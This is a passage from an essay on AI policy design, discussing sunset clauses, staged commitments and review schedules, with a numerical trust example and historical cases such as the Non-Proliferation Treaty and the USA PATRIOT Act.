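Governments can reduce the trust a rule needs by making the rule easier to undo. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. A staged commitment starts with a small obligation and adds larger ones if everyone keeps to it. A review date requires someone to reconsider a rule, but the rule may stay in force. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating all AI policies as provisional and planning from the start how to revise or withdraw them. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also presents flexible regulation as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Another is trying to predict how people would live with a technology under different rules.

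In the example, suppose a review would catch and reverse a betrayal nine times out of ten, cutting the loss from 50 to 1. The average loss from a betrayal is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, and the highest acceptable chance of betrayal rises from 2 to about 14 per cent. But the review works only if the authority can't control it. The worst authority is the most likely to cancel the review or fill the panel with allies, so courts, parliaments or other states should run it.

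Staged commitments let parties build a record while the stakes are low. By Laplace's rule, and with G still at 1, people can accept a possible loss of 1 from an authority with no record, 4 after three honest decisions and 10 after nine. Rival states might first exchange information about their largest data centres, then admit inspectors and only later accept limits on training. Here too, a dishonest state could behave well in the early stages. Each stage therefore needs its own verification, and the states should put off any step they can't reverse for as long as the danger allows.

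The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a large-scale example of staging. Some states were unwilling to accept permanent limits when they negotiated it, so it came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with regular reviews. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The time limit probably made the treaty easier to accept, and 25 years of experience gave members a record to judge it by. But the vote wasn't purely a sign of trust, because the United States and others lobbied hard for the extension. The commitment wasn't truly permanent either, since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. AI developers may not have 25 years to build a comparable record.

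Sunset clauses can fail because renewal becomes routine. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, set an expiry date for sixteen of its provisions. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, which supported the mass collection of telephone records, lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. Congress had to vote before the powers expired, but by then agencies had built programmes around them and could warn of the danger of losing them, an example of path dependence. An AI regulator could make the same case for keeping its own emergency powers.

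How often a rule is reviewed matters too. A review every five years might suit a building code, but AI models could change so much in that time that officials would be reviewing a rule for systems nobody still used. Very frequent reviews also cause problems, because companies might wait for a rule to lapse instead of complying with it, and lobbyists would get a new chance to weaken it each time. Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by meeting when something specific happens, such as a model passing a dangerous-capability test or an inspector finding a serious violation.

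Governments should also consider what happens if nobody acts. If officials could abuse a power, such as secret access to a laboratory's files, it is usually safer to let that power expire by default. It may be safer to keep a ban on irreversible research in force during the review and require a vote to lift it. Otherwise a deadlocked parliament could let the ban lapse, and a company could then publish a dangerous training method.
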